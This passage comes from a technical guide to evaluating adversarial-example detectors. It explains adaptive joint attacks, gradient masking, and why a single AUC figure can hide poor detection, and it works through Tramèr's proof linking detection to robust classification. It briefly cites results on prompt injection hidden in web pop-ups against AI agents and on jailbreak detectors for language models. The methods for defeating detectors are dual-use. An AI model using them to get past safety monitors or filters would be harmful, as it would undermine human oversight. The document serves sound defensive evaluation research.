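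Yun and colleagues' detector, which looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers, did much worse under a joint attack. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was above 0.99 against FGSM and against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks on classifiers. Under a joint PGD attack with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, the system protected only 21% to 23% of correctly classified images at a 5% FPR. The joint attack was limited to changes of about 0.03, while the FGSM test allowed 0.05, so a larger limit cannot explain why the joint attack was more successful than FGSM.

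Yun and colleagues also measured the conflict between the attacker's two aims. On 99.8% of 1,000 attacked images, the direction that raised the classification loss fastest also raised one of the detector's two component scores. A conflict like this slows the attack, but the attack still succeeded against this detector.

Each competing detector in a comparison also needs to be tested with an attack on its own score. Otherwise the comparison may only show which detector faced the weakest attack.

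### Vary the attack and combine the results image by image

Evaluators should vary the step size, the number of steps, the starting point, the target class and the norm. Ten steps of 0.5/255, for example, can change a value by at most 5/255, so they cannot reach a limit of 8/255. Evaluators should increase the number of steps until the success ratio stops rising. Joe and colleagues arrived at 1,000 steps this way.

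A detector fails on an image if any allowed change gets past it. Suppose one attack succeeds on images 1 to 300 out of 1,000 and another on images 201 to 450. The better attack has a success rate of 30%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on 45% of the images. For each defence, Joe and colleagues report the worst result from any single step size. Counting an image as a success if any step size worked on it could have raised their ratios but not lowered them. The attack should also save any successful image it finds along the way, since later steps may undo the success.

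In another detector study, *GraphRectify* (2026), Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran four joint attacks, modelled on FGSM, PGD, APGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, for every dataset, method and random seed. All four had an L-infinity limit of 8/255, so these tests varied the attack method but not the norm. Their verifier's results were much weaker under L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, which shows that the norm matters too.

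### Check every image that counts as a success

For each successful attack, the evaluators should save the altered image as an 8-bit file, reload it, and recompute its label, score and distance from the original. Rounding to whole colour values can undo an attack that worked only with fractional ones.

An attack that exceeds its limit makes the detector look worse than it is. It is easier to miss an attack that is weaker than intended, which makes the detector look better. Many programs rescale colour values before passing them to the network, for instance by dividing them by about 0.25. If the program applies the limit of 8/255 after that step, the attacker can change the original values by only about 2/255. *GraphRectify* avoids this by converting the limit and step size for each dataset.

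In their verifier study, Vashagh and Razavi-Far checked every altered image they counted and found none over the limit. They also reported that the attacks produced the chosen wrong label at least 96.4% of the time, which helps readers judge the attack separately from the detector.

### Look for hidden gradients

An attack that follows gradients can fail even when adversarial examples exist nearby. Researchers call this gradient masking, or hidden gradients. It can happen in several ways:

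- **Saturation.** If the true class scores 40 points above the rest, the softmax gives each wrong class a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Ordinary computer arithmetic may round the loss and its gradient to zero, and PGD then stays where it is. Joe and colleagues avoided this in their attacks on softmax classifiers by using the scores from before the softmax.
- **Flat steps.** Yun and colleagues' detector converts its scores to ranks among clean scores. A small change to the image usually leaves the rank unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. They replaced this step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients for the attack.
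- **Randomness.** If the system alters each input at random, a gradient computed for one random draw may point the wrong way for the next. The attacker can average the gradient over many draws.

Joe and colleagues ran two checks for hidden gradients. The first compared full-access attacks with attacks that only query the model. An attacker with full access can do everything a query attacker can, so if a query attack does better, the full-access attack must be weaker than it could be. Cluster separation passed this check because no query attack did better than PGD, a full-access attack.

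The second check raises the limit until any change is allowed. The attacker could then replace the image with a clean one from another class that the detector accepts, so success should approach 100%. With an L-infinity limit of 1.0, PGD had a 100% success rate against cluster separation on both datasets, at 2% FPR on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10. Joe and colleagues also tried an L2 limit of 6.0 on MNIST, where the success rate was 94% at 2% FPR. Two MNIST images can be as far as 28 apart in the L2 norm, so a limit of 6.0 still rules out many changes, and the lower success rate does not show that the gradients were hidden.

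The results for other defences show that the checks work. On MNIST with an L-infinity limit of 0.3, the undefended classifier had an AUC of 0.98 against PGD but 0.76 against NES, which uses no gradients. The second check reveals the same weakness in PGD at a limit of 1.0, where, as mentioned earlier, its success rate against that classifier was 1%. Against TRADES at the same limit and 5% FPR, PGD succeeded on 81% of MNIST images, so it missed some adversarial examples there too.

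### What the checks cannot rule out

Failing either check shows that the attack was too weak, but an attack can pass both and still be too weak. Cluster separation passed both, yet on MNIST the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded far more often than PGD within the same L2 limit. An attack may succeed when the limit is huge and still miss the few small changes that work.

The query check also depends on the strength of the query attack. Yun and colleagues used SimBA, with 1,000 queries per image. It cut the undefended classifier's accuracy to 5.5%, but the system with the detector still protected 97.6% of images. Their joint gradient attack was much stronger, reducing that share to between 21% and 23%. However, SimBA used only the classifier's output and did not target the detector's score. The check would be more useful if the query attack could also use that score.

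Independent re-tests are more demanding because someone other than the designers tries to break the detector. Tramèr writes that re-tests of many detectors ended in "complete breaks", citing the 2017 work of Carlini and Wagner and a 2020 study he wrote with three colleagues. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) reduced the detection rates of four published detectors to 0%. For one of the four, the originally reported attack success rate was 2%, and their attack raised it to 100% within the same perturbation limit. The original rate was low because the first attack was weak, and the same could be true for any detector that only its designers have attacked.

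### What to report

A results table should give the following for every norm and perturbation limit:

- the attack success ratio or detection rate at a stated low FPR, such as 1%;
- the FPR measured on fresh clean data;
- the AUC, as a supplement;
- the accuracy on clean images;
- the spread over several training runs with different random seeds.

Attack results alone can make a detector look perfect, so they need to be reported with its false alarm rate. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example from AI systems that operate web pages, where attackers hide instructions in pop-ups. Retraining a detector on these attacks cut the share that succeeded against one system from 91.5% to 0%. But false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9%, and for a second system they rose to 76.7%.

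Many papers don't report the false positive rate at the threshold they used. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) surveyed defences for language models that look up documents, where an attacker may plant false ones, and found no reported rate for twelve of the defences.

Under one version of the joint attack, the detector of Yun and colleagues protected 20.7% of images at 5% FPR, with a standard deviation of 8.0 points over five runs with different seeds. Under another version it protected 23.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The gap of 2.7 points is well within the variation between runs, so it may be due to chance.

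A single run can be very misleading. MTK judges each prompt by comparing it with 1,600 randomly selected stored prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues changed only this selection, MTK's detection rate for one type of attack on the language model Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. They also ran MTK with 50 random seeds on each of four models. The seed used in the published program gave the best average AUC on three models and the second best on the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues do not speculate about why MTK's designers chose those seeds.

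### How a high AUC can hide poor detection

The AUC averages the detection rate over all false positive rates, including those that no operator would accept. Suppose a test has 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images. Of the clean images, 970 score below every attacked image and 30 score above every attacked image. A random attacked image then scores higher than a random clean one 97% of the time, so the AUC is 0.97. At 1% FPR, the detector can reject only 10 clean images, so its threshold must lie among the scores of those 30, above every attacked image. It therefore detects none of the attacked images, although it would detect all of them at 3% FPR.

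A detector may catch only a modest share of attacked inputs at a low FPR, even when clean and attacked scores follow two bell curves of equal width, as the next table assumes.

| AUC | Caught at 5% FPR | Caught at 1% FPR | Caught at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 32% | 13% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 57% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 58% |

Real detectors can do much worse than this. On the language model Llama-3, MTK had an average AUC of 0.96 over twelve types of jailbreak but caught only 17% of the attacks at a threshold set for 1% FPR. On Llama-2, its AUC for one type was 0.94. It caught 11% of those attacks at 5.4% FPR and all of them at 7.6%, much like the example with 1,000 images. If its scores had followed two bell curves with the same AUC, it would have caught about 73% of the attacks at 5.4% FPR.

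Tehabsim and colleagues therefore recommend reporting detection separately for each type of attack at a low false positive rate, and using the AUC only as a complement. They tested existing jailbreaks that were not designed to evade the detectors, but the advice also applies to images because it concerns how detectors turn scores into decisions.

### When attacks are rare

Even a good detection rate at 1% FPR can leave an operator with almost nothing but false alarms. If π is the share of inputs that are attacks, d the detection rate and a the FPR, the share of alarms that are real is

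$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)\,a}$$

Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is an attack, and the detector catches 60% of attacks with a 1% false positive rate. Out of a million inputs, 100 are attacks, and the detector catches 60 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 clean inputs, which gives 9,999 false alarms. So 60 of its 10,059 alarms, or about 0.6%, are for real attacks.

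Raising the detection rate would hardly help, since only about 1% of alarms would be real even if the detector caught every attack. At a 60% detection rate, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.006% for half the alarms to be real. CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images are too few to confirm such a low rate, because we would expect less than one false alarm among them.

Test sets usually contain far more than 1 attack in 10,000 inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets its threshold for a 2% false positive rate and reports precision, the share of alarms that are real, on a test set in which half the images are adversarial. At that false positive rate, a detector that caught 60% of attacks would have a precision of 97% on such a set, but only 0.3% if 1 input in 10,000 were an attack.

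How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. Asking a user to take another photograph is much less work than having a person review 10,000 images, but it also gives an attacker another try. If each attempt independently has a 40% chance of getting past the detector, an attacker has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

### Warning signs in a results table

| What the table shows | What it suggests | What to run next |
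|---|---|---|
| Attack success falls when the perturbation limit rises | The attack misses small changes that it could still use | Start from the successful images at the smaller limit; use smaller steps |
| A query or transfer attack beats the full-access attack | Hidden gradients or an unsuitable loss | Use scores from before the softmax; replace flat steps with smooth ones; start from the images the other attack found |
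| Success stays well below 100% when any change is allowed | The attack gets stuck | Start from a clean image of another class that the detector accepts |
| FGSM succeeds more often than PGD | Poor step size or too few steps | Try several step sizes; add steps until success levels off |
| Two attacks with the same norm and limit give very different results | At least one attack is weak against this defence | Run both on every defence and combine the successes image by image |
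| The attack fools the classifier, but the detector rejects nearly every altered image | The attack ignores the detector, or λ is too small | Try larger values of λ; attack the detector alone to see whether its score can fall |
| The AUC is high, but there is no detection rate at a low FPR | Clean and attacked scores may overlap at the threshold | Compute detection at 1% FPR from the same scores |
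| The FPR is only a target | The real rate may be several times higher | Measure it on fresh clean data from the intended use |
| All attacks use the norm and limit from training | Protection may not extend to other changes | Test other norms and larger limits |
| There is one figure per test and no spread | Small differences may be due to chance | Repeat the training and the attack with several seeds |

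## Checking a detection claim against known limits of robust classification

A reviewer can also check a detection claim without attacking the detector. Tramèr compares two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10. The first is that a classifier reaches 90% robust accuracy against L-infinity changes of up to 4/255. The second is that a classifier with a detector reaches the same robust accuracy at 8/255. Most researchers would doubt the first claim, because the best result at the time was about 79%. The second is harder to judge, because few detection results have held up long enough to compare it with. Tramèr proves that the two claims are equivalent, apart from the amount of computation required.

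### Turning a detector into a classifier

The theorem concerns robust accuracy with rejection, the share of images on which a classifier and detector together are robust. To be robust on an image, the system must label the clean version correctly and, after any change within ε, either reject the altered version or label it correctly. A plain classifier cannot reject, so it must label every altered version correctly.

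Suppose the system has a robust accuracy with rejection of A at distance ε. Tramèr uses it to build a plain classifier with a robust accuracy of at least A at distance ε/2. Given an image x̂, which an attacker may have altered, the new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the system on x̂. If it returns a label, return the same label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search for an image x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that the system accepts, and return the label of x′.
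3. If no such image exists, return a random label.

To see why this works, take an image x with true label y on which the system is robust up to ε. The attacker moves it to x̂, at most ε/2 away. If the classifier stops at step 1, the label must be y, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it stops at step 2, the triangle inequality gives

$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

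so x′ is also within ε of x. The system accepts x′, so it must label it y. The classifier never reaches step 3, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. The new classifier is therefore right on every image where the system was robust. It also labels clean images at least as accurately, since step 1 keeps every label the system gives.

An example with a single colour value shows why the distance has to be halved. Let x be 100 and ε be 8, and suppose the system labels values from 98 to 102 correctly and rejects all others between 92 and 108. The attacker moves the value to 104, which the system rejects. The classifier then searches from 100 to 108, where the system accepts only the values from 100 to 102, all with the right label. If the attacker could move the value to 106, the same search would run from 102 to 110, and the system might accept 109 with a wrong label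 because its guarantee ends at 108.

The search in step 2 makes the classifier impractical. With ε/2 = 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can be set to up to nine integers, which gives about 10²⁹³¹ candidate images. Gradient descent might find an accepted image much sooner, but it isn't guaranteed to. Trying it would still test the detector, because if the search starts from an image altered by at most ε/2 and finds an accepted image with a wrong label, that image is within ε of the original and is a successful attack.

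### The same argument in error-correcting codes

Tramèr compares the construction to the standard result that a code which can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Suppose a sender transmits one bit as either 000 or 111. Changing one or two bits never turns one codeword into the other, so the receiver can detect up to two errors. To correct errors, the receiver picks the nearest codeword. If the sender transmitted 000, this corrects one error, since 100 is closer to 000, but not two, since 110 is closer to 111.

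A clean image corresponds to a codeword, and an altered image to a message with errors. Searching for a nearby accepted image corresponds to looking for the nearest codeword. But the classifier doesn't need to recover the original image, because any accepted image within the search distance has the right label.

### Turning a classifier into a detector

The converse of the theorem also holds. A classifier with robust accuracy A at ε/2 yields a detector whose robust accuracy with rejection is at least A at ε. The detector runs the classifier on x̂ and searches for any image within ε/2 of x̂ that the classifier labels differently. It rejects x̂ if it finds one and otherwise returns the classifier's label for x̂.

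Suppose the classifier assigns the correct label y to every image within ε/2 of x, and the attacker moves x by at most ε to x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier assigns the same label to every image within ε/2 of x̂. The image halfway between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so its label is y. The label of x̂ is therefore also y, which is correct.

Tramèr states this result for any metric, but the proof requires an image halfway between two others, which doesn't exist under some metrics. For example, if an attacker changes 25 pixels, any image in between differs from the original or the altered image by at least 13 pixels, which is more than half. A halfway image does exist under the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms.

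Unlike the first construction, this one lowers clean accuracy. The detector accepts a clean image only if the classifier gives the same label to every input within ε/2 of it, so the detector's clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy. If the classifier has 79% robust accuracy, the detector rejects or mislabels 21% of clean images. A classifier with certified robustness makes a practical approximation possible, because a proof can replace the search over nearby inputs. The detector then rejects every image for which the proof fails, including some that it could safely accept.

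### Why an impractical classifier is still a useful test

The construction is informative because, Tramèr argues, even unlimited computation does not make robust classification easy, as far as anyone knows. The new classifier uses a finished detector and needs no further training data, so a strong detection claim implies that the same data are enough for an equally strong classifier at half the distance.

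Data seem to limit robustness more than computation does. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, in an artificial task of separating two Gaussian distributions, a robust classifier needs more data than an ordinary one, however much computation is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images but much less on new ones. Computation is the obstacle in some artificial tasks, but Tramèr considers these unlike natural images, which people recognise quickly despite small changes.

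Newer results support the argument only partly. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues added images generated by a diffusion model to the CIFAR-10 training set. With the same network and number of epochs, accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.9% with real images alone and 73.8% when 90% of the images were generated. A larger network and longer training raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.3% to 75.0%. If the diffusion model was trained only on CIFAR-10's training images, the generated images also count as extra computation, not extra data. But all this computation happens during training, whereas Tramèr's classifier uses its computation to search around each new image.

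The theorem also extends some known limits on classifiers to detectors. Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2019 that, for certain tasks, a classifier with high clean accuracy must have low robust accuracy. If no classifier with 95% clean accuracy could exceed 60% robust accuracy at 4/255, then no detector with 95% clean accuracy could exceed 60% robust accuracy at 8/255. The theorem makes the detector's distance twice the classifier's, although Tramèr's paper prints it as half in this result.

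### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr applied the test to 14 detectors whose papers reported either a robust error or matching rates of false alarms and missed attacks. A single AUC is not enough to calculate robust accuracy. Where a paper gave the two rates, he used a cautious lower bound:

$$\text{robust accuracy with rejection} \ \ge\ 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{missed attacks} - \text{clean error}$$

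This subtracts an image twice if, for example, the classifier mislabels it and the detector also wrongly rejects it, so the detectors' real claims may be stronger than the bound.

Raghuram and colleagues' CIFAR-10 detector had a clean error of 5%, missed 19% of attacks and rejected 20% of clean images at an L2 limit of 4.0. These results imply that a classifier could reach at least 56% accuracy under attack at a limit of 2.0, but the best classifier at that limit reached only 10%. The team had also tested its detector on MNIST with a limit of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of another digit. An attacker could often substitute a different digit within that limit, so the good result reflects a weak attack.

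The table shows six of the comparisons.

| Detector | Dataset and limit | Claimed, at least | Best classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST, L-infinity 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Ma and colleagues (LID) | MNIST, L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Yin and colleagues (*GAT*) | CIFAR-10, L2 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Feinman and colleagues (kernel density) | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
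| Lee and colleagues (Mahalanobis) | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, L-infinity 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

Of the 14 detectors, 12 implied a classifier better than the best one known. Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far better, which is true of most of them, but for three detectors the gap was only two to seven percentage points. The other two were a CIFAR-10 detector by Roth and colleagues (66% implied, 79% best known) and an ImageNet detector by Jha and colleagues (30% implied, 55% best known).

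Most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector. Tramèr treats those results as claims about every possible attack, which is fair when a paper presents its detector as robust in general. None of the papers claimed a breakthrough in classification.

Certified systems are a useful comparison because their robustness figures are proven. A certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues reached 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255. The converse theorem implies that this classifier can be turned into an impractical detector with 39% at 8/255, where the practical certified detector of Sheikholeslami and colleagues reached 37%. When both limits are doubled, the figures are 33% for the classifier and 32% for the practical detector. Tramèr cautions that the theorem is less informative for certified systems, because unlimited computation clearly helps certification by making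 it possible to check every allowed change.

### Cluster separation on CIFAR-10

In Joe and colleagues' results, cluster separation has a robust accuracy with rejection of about 50% under untargeted PGD with an L-infinity limit of 0.03. This implies a classifier with 50% robust accuracy at 0.015, which is just under 4/255. The best classifier that Tramèr cites reached about 79% at 4/255, so the claim is well within known limits.

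At a limit of 0.06, the figure for cluster separation is about 32%, which implies a classifier with 32% robust accuracy at 0.03. In late 2020, RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers tested with AutoAttack, listed a classifier with 57% robust accuracy at the slightly larger limit of 8/255, trained without extra data, so this claim passes too. The 32% is probably too high because it comes from PGD alone. The momentum attack had a higher success ratio at 0.06 and would lower the figure to 27% or less.

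Both results are also well below what the converse theorem allows. Under that theorem, the 79% classifier yields an impractical detector that reaches 79% at a perturbation limit of 8/255, while cluster separation reaches 50% at nearly the same limit. The 57% classifier yields another impractical detector that reaches 57% at 16/255, while cluster separation reaches 32% at 0.06.

For a classifier that never rejects anything, robust accuracy with rejection equals robust accuracy, so at the smaller limit the 57% classifier beats cluster separation's 50% without a detector. However, it used a much larger network, and the two figures come from different tests, which can give different results for the same method. RobustBench lists TRADES with 53% at 0.031 without rejection, while the figures of Joe and colleagues give it 49% at 0.03 with rejection. Rejecting 1% of clean images cannot explain that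 gap, so a difference of three or four points between these sources means little.

### The 2026 verifier

For the verifier of Vashagh and Razavi-Far under PGD at 8/255, robust accuracy with rejection is roughly

$$0.93 \times 0.94 \times 0.43 \approx 0.38$$

The factors are the classifier's accuracy, the share of clean images the detector accepted and the share of successful attacks it caught. The result implies a classifier with 38% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255, so this claim is also within known limits.

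The true figure is probably lower than 38%, because the test aimed each attack at one chosen wrong label. Each CIFAR-10 image has nine wrong labels, and it counts toward robust accuracy with rejection only if attacks aimed at all nine fail. If half of the images that withstood the test were vulnerable to an attack aimed at another label, the figure would drop to 19%. Against cluster separation at a limit of 0.03, attacks succeeded about twice as often when they could produce any wrong label as when they had to produce a particular one.

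A smaller error instead makes the result too low. The 43% covers only attacks that made the classifier give the chosen label, and up to 3.6% of attacks did not. Counting all of those as failed attacks would raise the result to about 39%.

Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network from 2017 has 44% robust accuracy on RobustBench at the same limit. It does this without rejecting any inputs, although it labels fewer clean images correctly.

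### The comparison with current records

Robust classifiers have improved considerably since 2020. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). Wu and colleagues reached 75.0%, with 95.8% accuracy on clean images.

The highest robust accuracy found is 75.3%, from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024). *MeanSparse* modifies an already trained network that had 73.7%. When a value inside the network is close to its average, the modified network replaces it with that average, which blocks many of the small shifts an attack relies on. The replacement also makes the gradient zero at those points, which can hinder attacks that use gradients. AutoAttack includes an attack that needs no gradients, but the 1.6-point gain is still less certain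 than the original 73.7%.

These records appear to be current. *VanillaBench* (2026) used a RobustBench list of 98 CIFAR-10 models for this limit, none published after 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' network first, while Amini and colleagues claim first place for theirs. The difference between the two networks is too small to affect the comparison below.

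| Detector and limit | Robust accuracy with rejection | Best classifier at about half the limit, 2020–2022 | Best found by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster separation, L-infinity 0.03 | 50% | 79% | at least 79% |
| Cluster separation, L-infinity 0.06 | 32% | 57% | 75% |
| Cluster separation, L2 1.0 | 43% | 75% | 87% |
| Verifier, L-infinity 8/255 | at most about 39% | – | at least 79% |

Today's best classifiers reach about 75% at 8/255 without rejecting anything, roughly twice the verifier's figure at that limit.

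The test also becomes easier to pass as records rise. In 2020, a detector with 70% at 16/255 would have implied a classifier better than any on RobustBench, where the best had 66% at 8/255 even with extra data, but the same claim would pass today. Some claims still fail. The detector of Lee and colleagues implies 81% at 10/255, which is above the current record at the smaller limit of 8/255. The RADAR detectors of Lapid and colleagues imply up to about 89% at 8/255, if their reported success rates of 0% are accurate.

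Robust accuracy may also have a fixed ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that it will level off near 90% at 8/255, however large the networks and datasets become. In a small study, they showed people the altered images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy also levels off near 90%, because some of these images no longer show the original object. A claim of 95% for a detector at 16/255 would therefore imply a classifier that is more accurate than people at 8/255.

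### What the test cannot settle

A claim can pass this check and still be wrong. At 8/255, any figure up to about 79% is compatible with the classification record, so a claim of 60% would pass even if the detector protected no images. Only attacks on the detector can expose that error. A claim that fails the check could still be true, since the detector might be a real breakthrough. Tramèr argues that its designers should then say so and expect the scrutiny that such a claim would get.

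The theorem also covers only detectors that judge one input at a time and have to withstand every change within the limit. A detector may therefore reliably catch FGSM images, transfer attacks and attackers who don't know it exists without this implying anything about robust classification. The theorem also doesn't cover a system like *AdvQDet*, which compares each query with earlier ones and may therefore treat the same image differently at different times.

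The proof also doesn't cover some kinds of change, such as patch attacks, in which the attacker can alter one block of neighbouring pixels in any way. Researchers usually measure such a change by the size of the block, and this measure does not obey the triangle inequality. Two patches in opposite corners can each be small, but no small block contains both, so the proof fails at the step where it adds the two distances.
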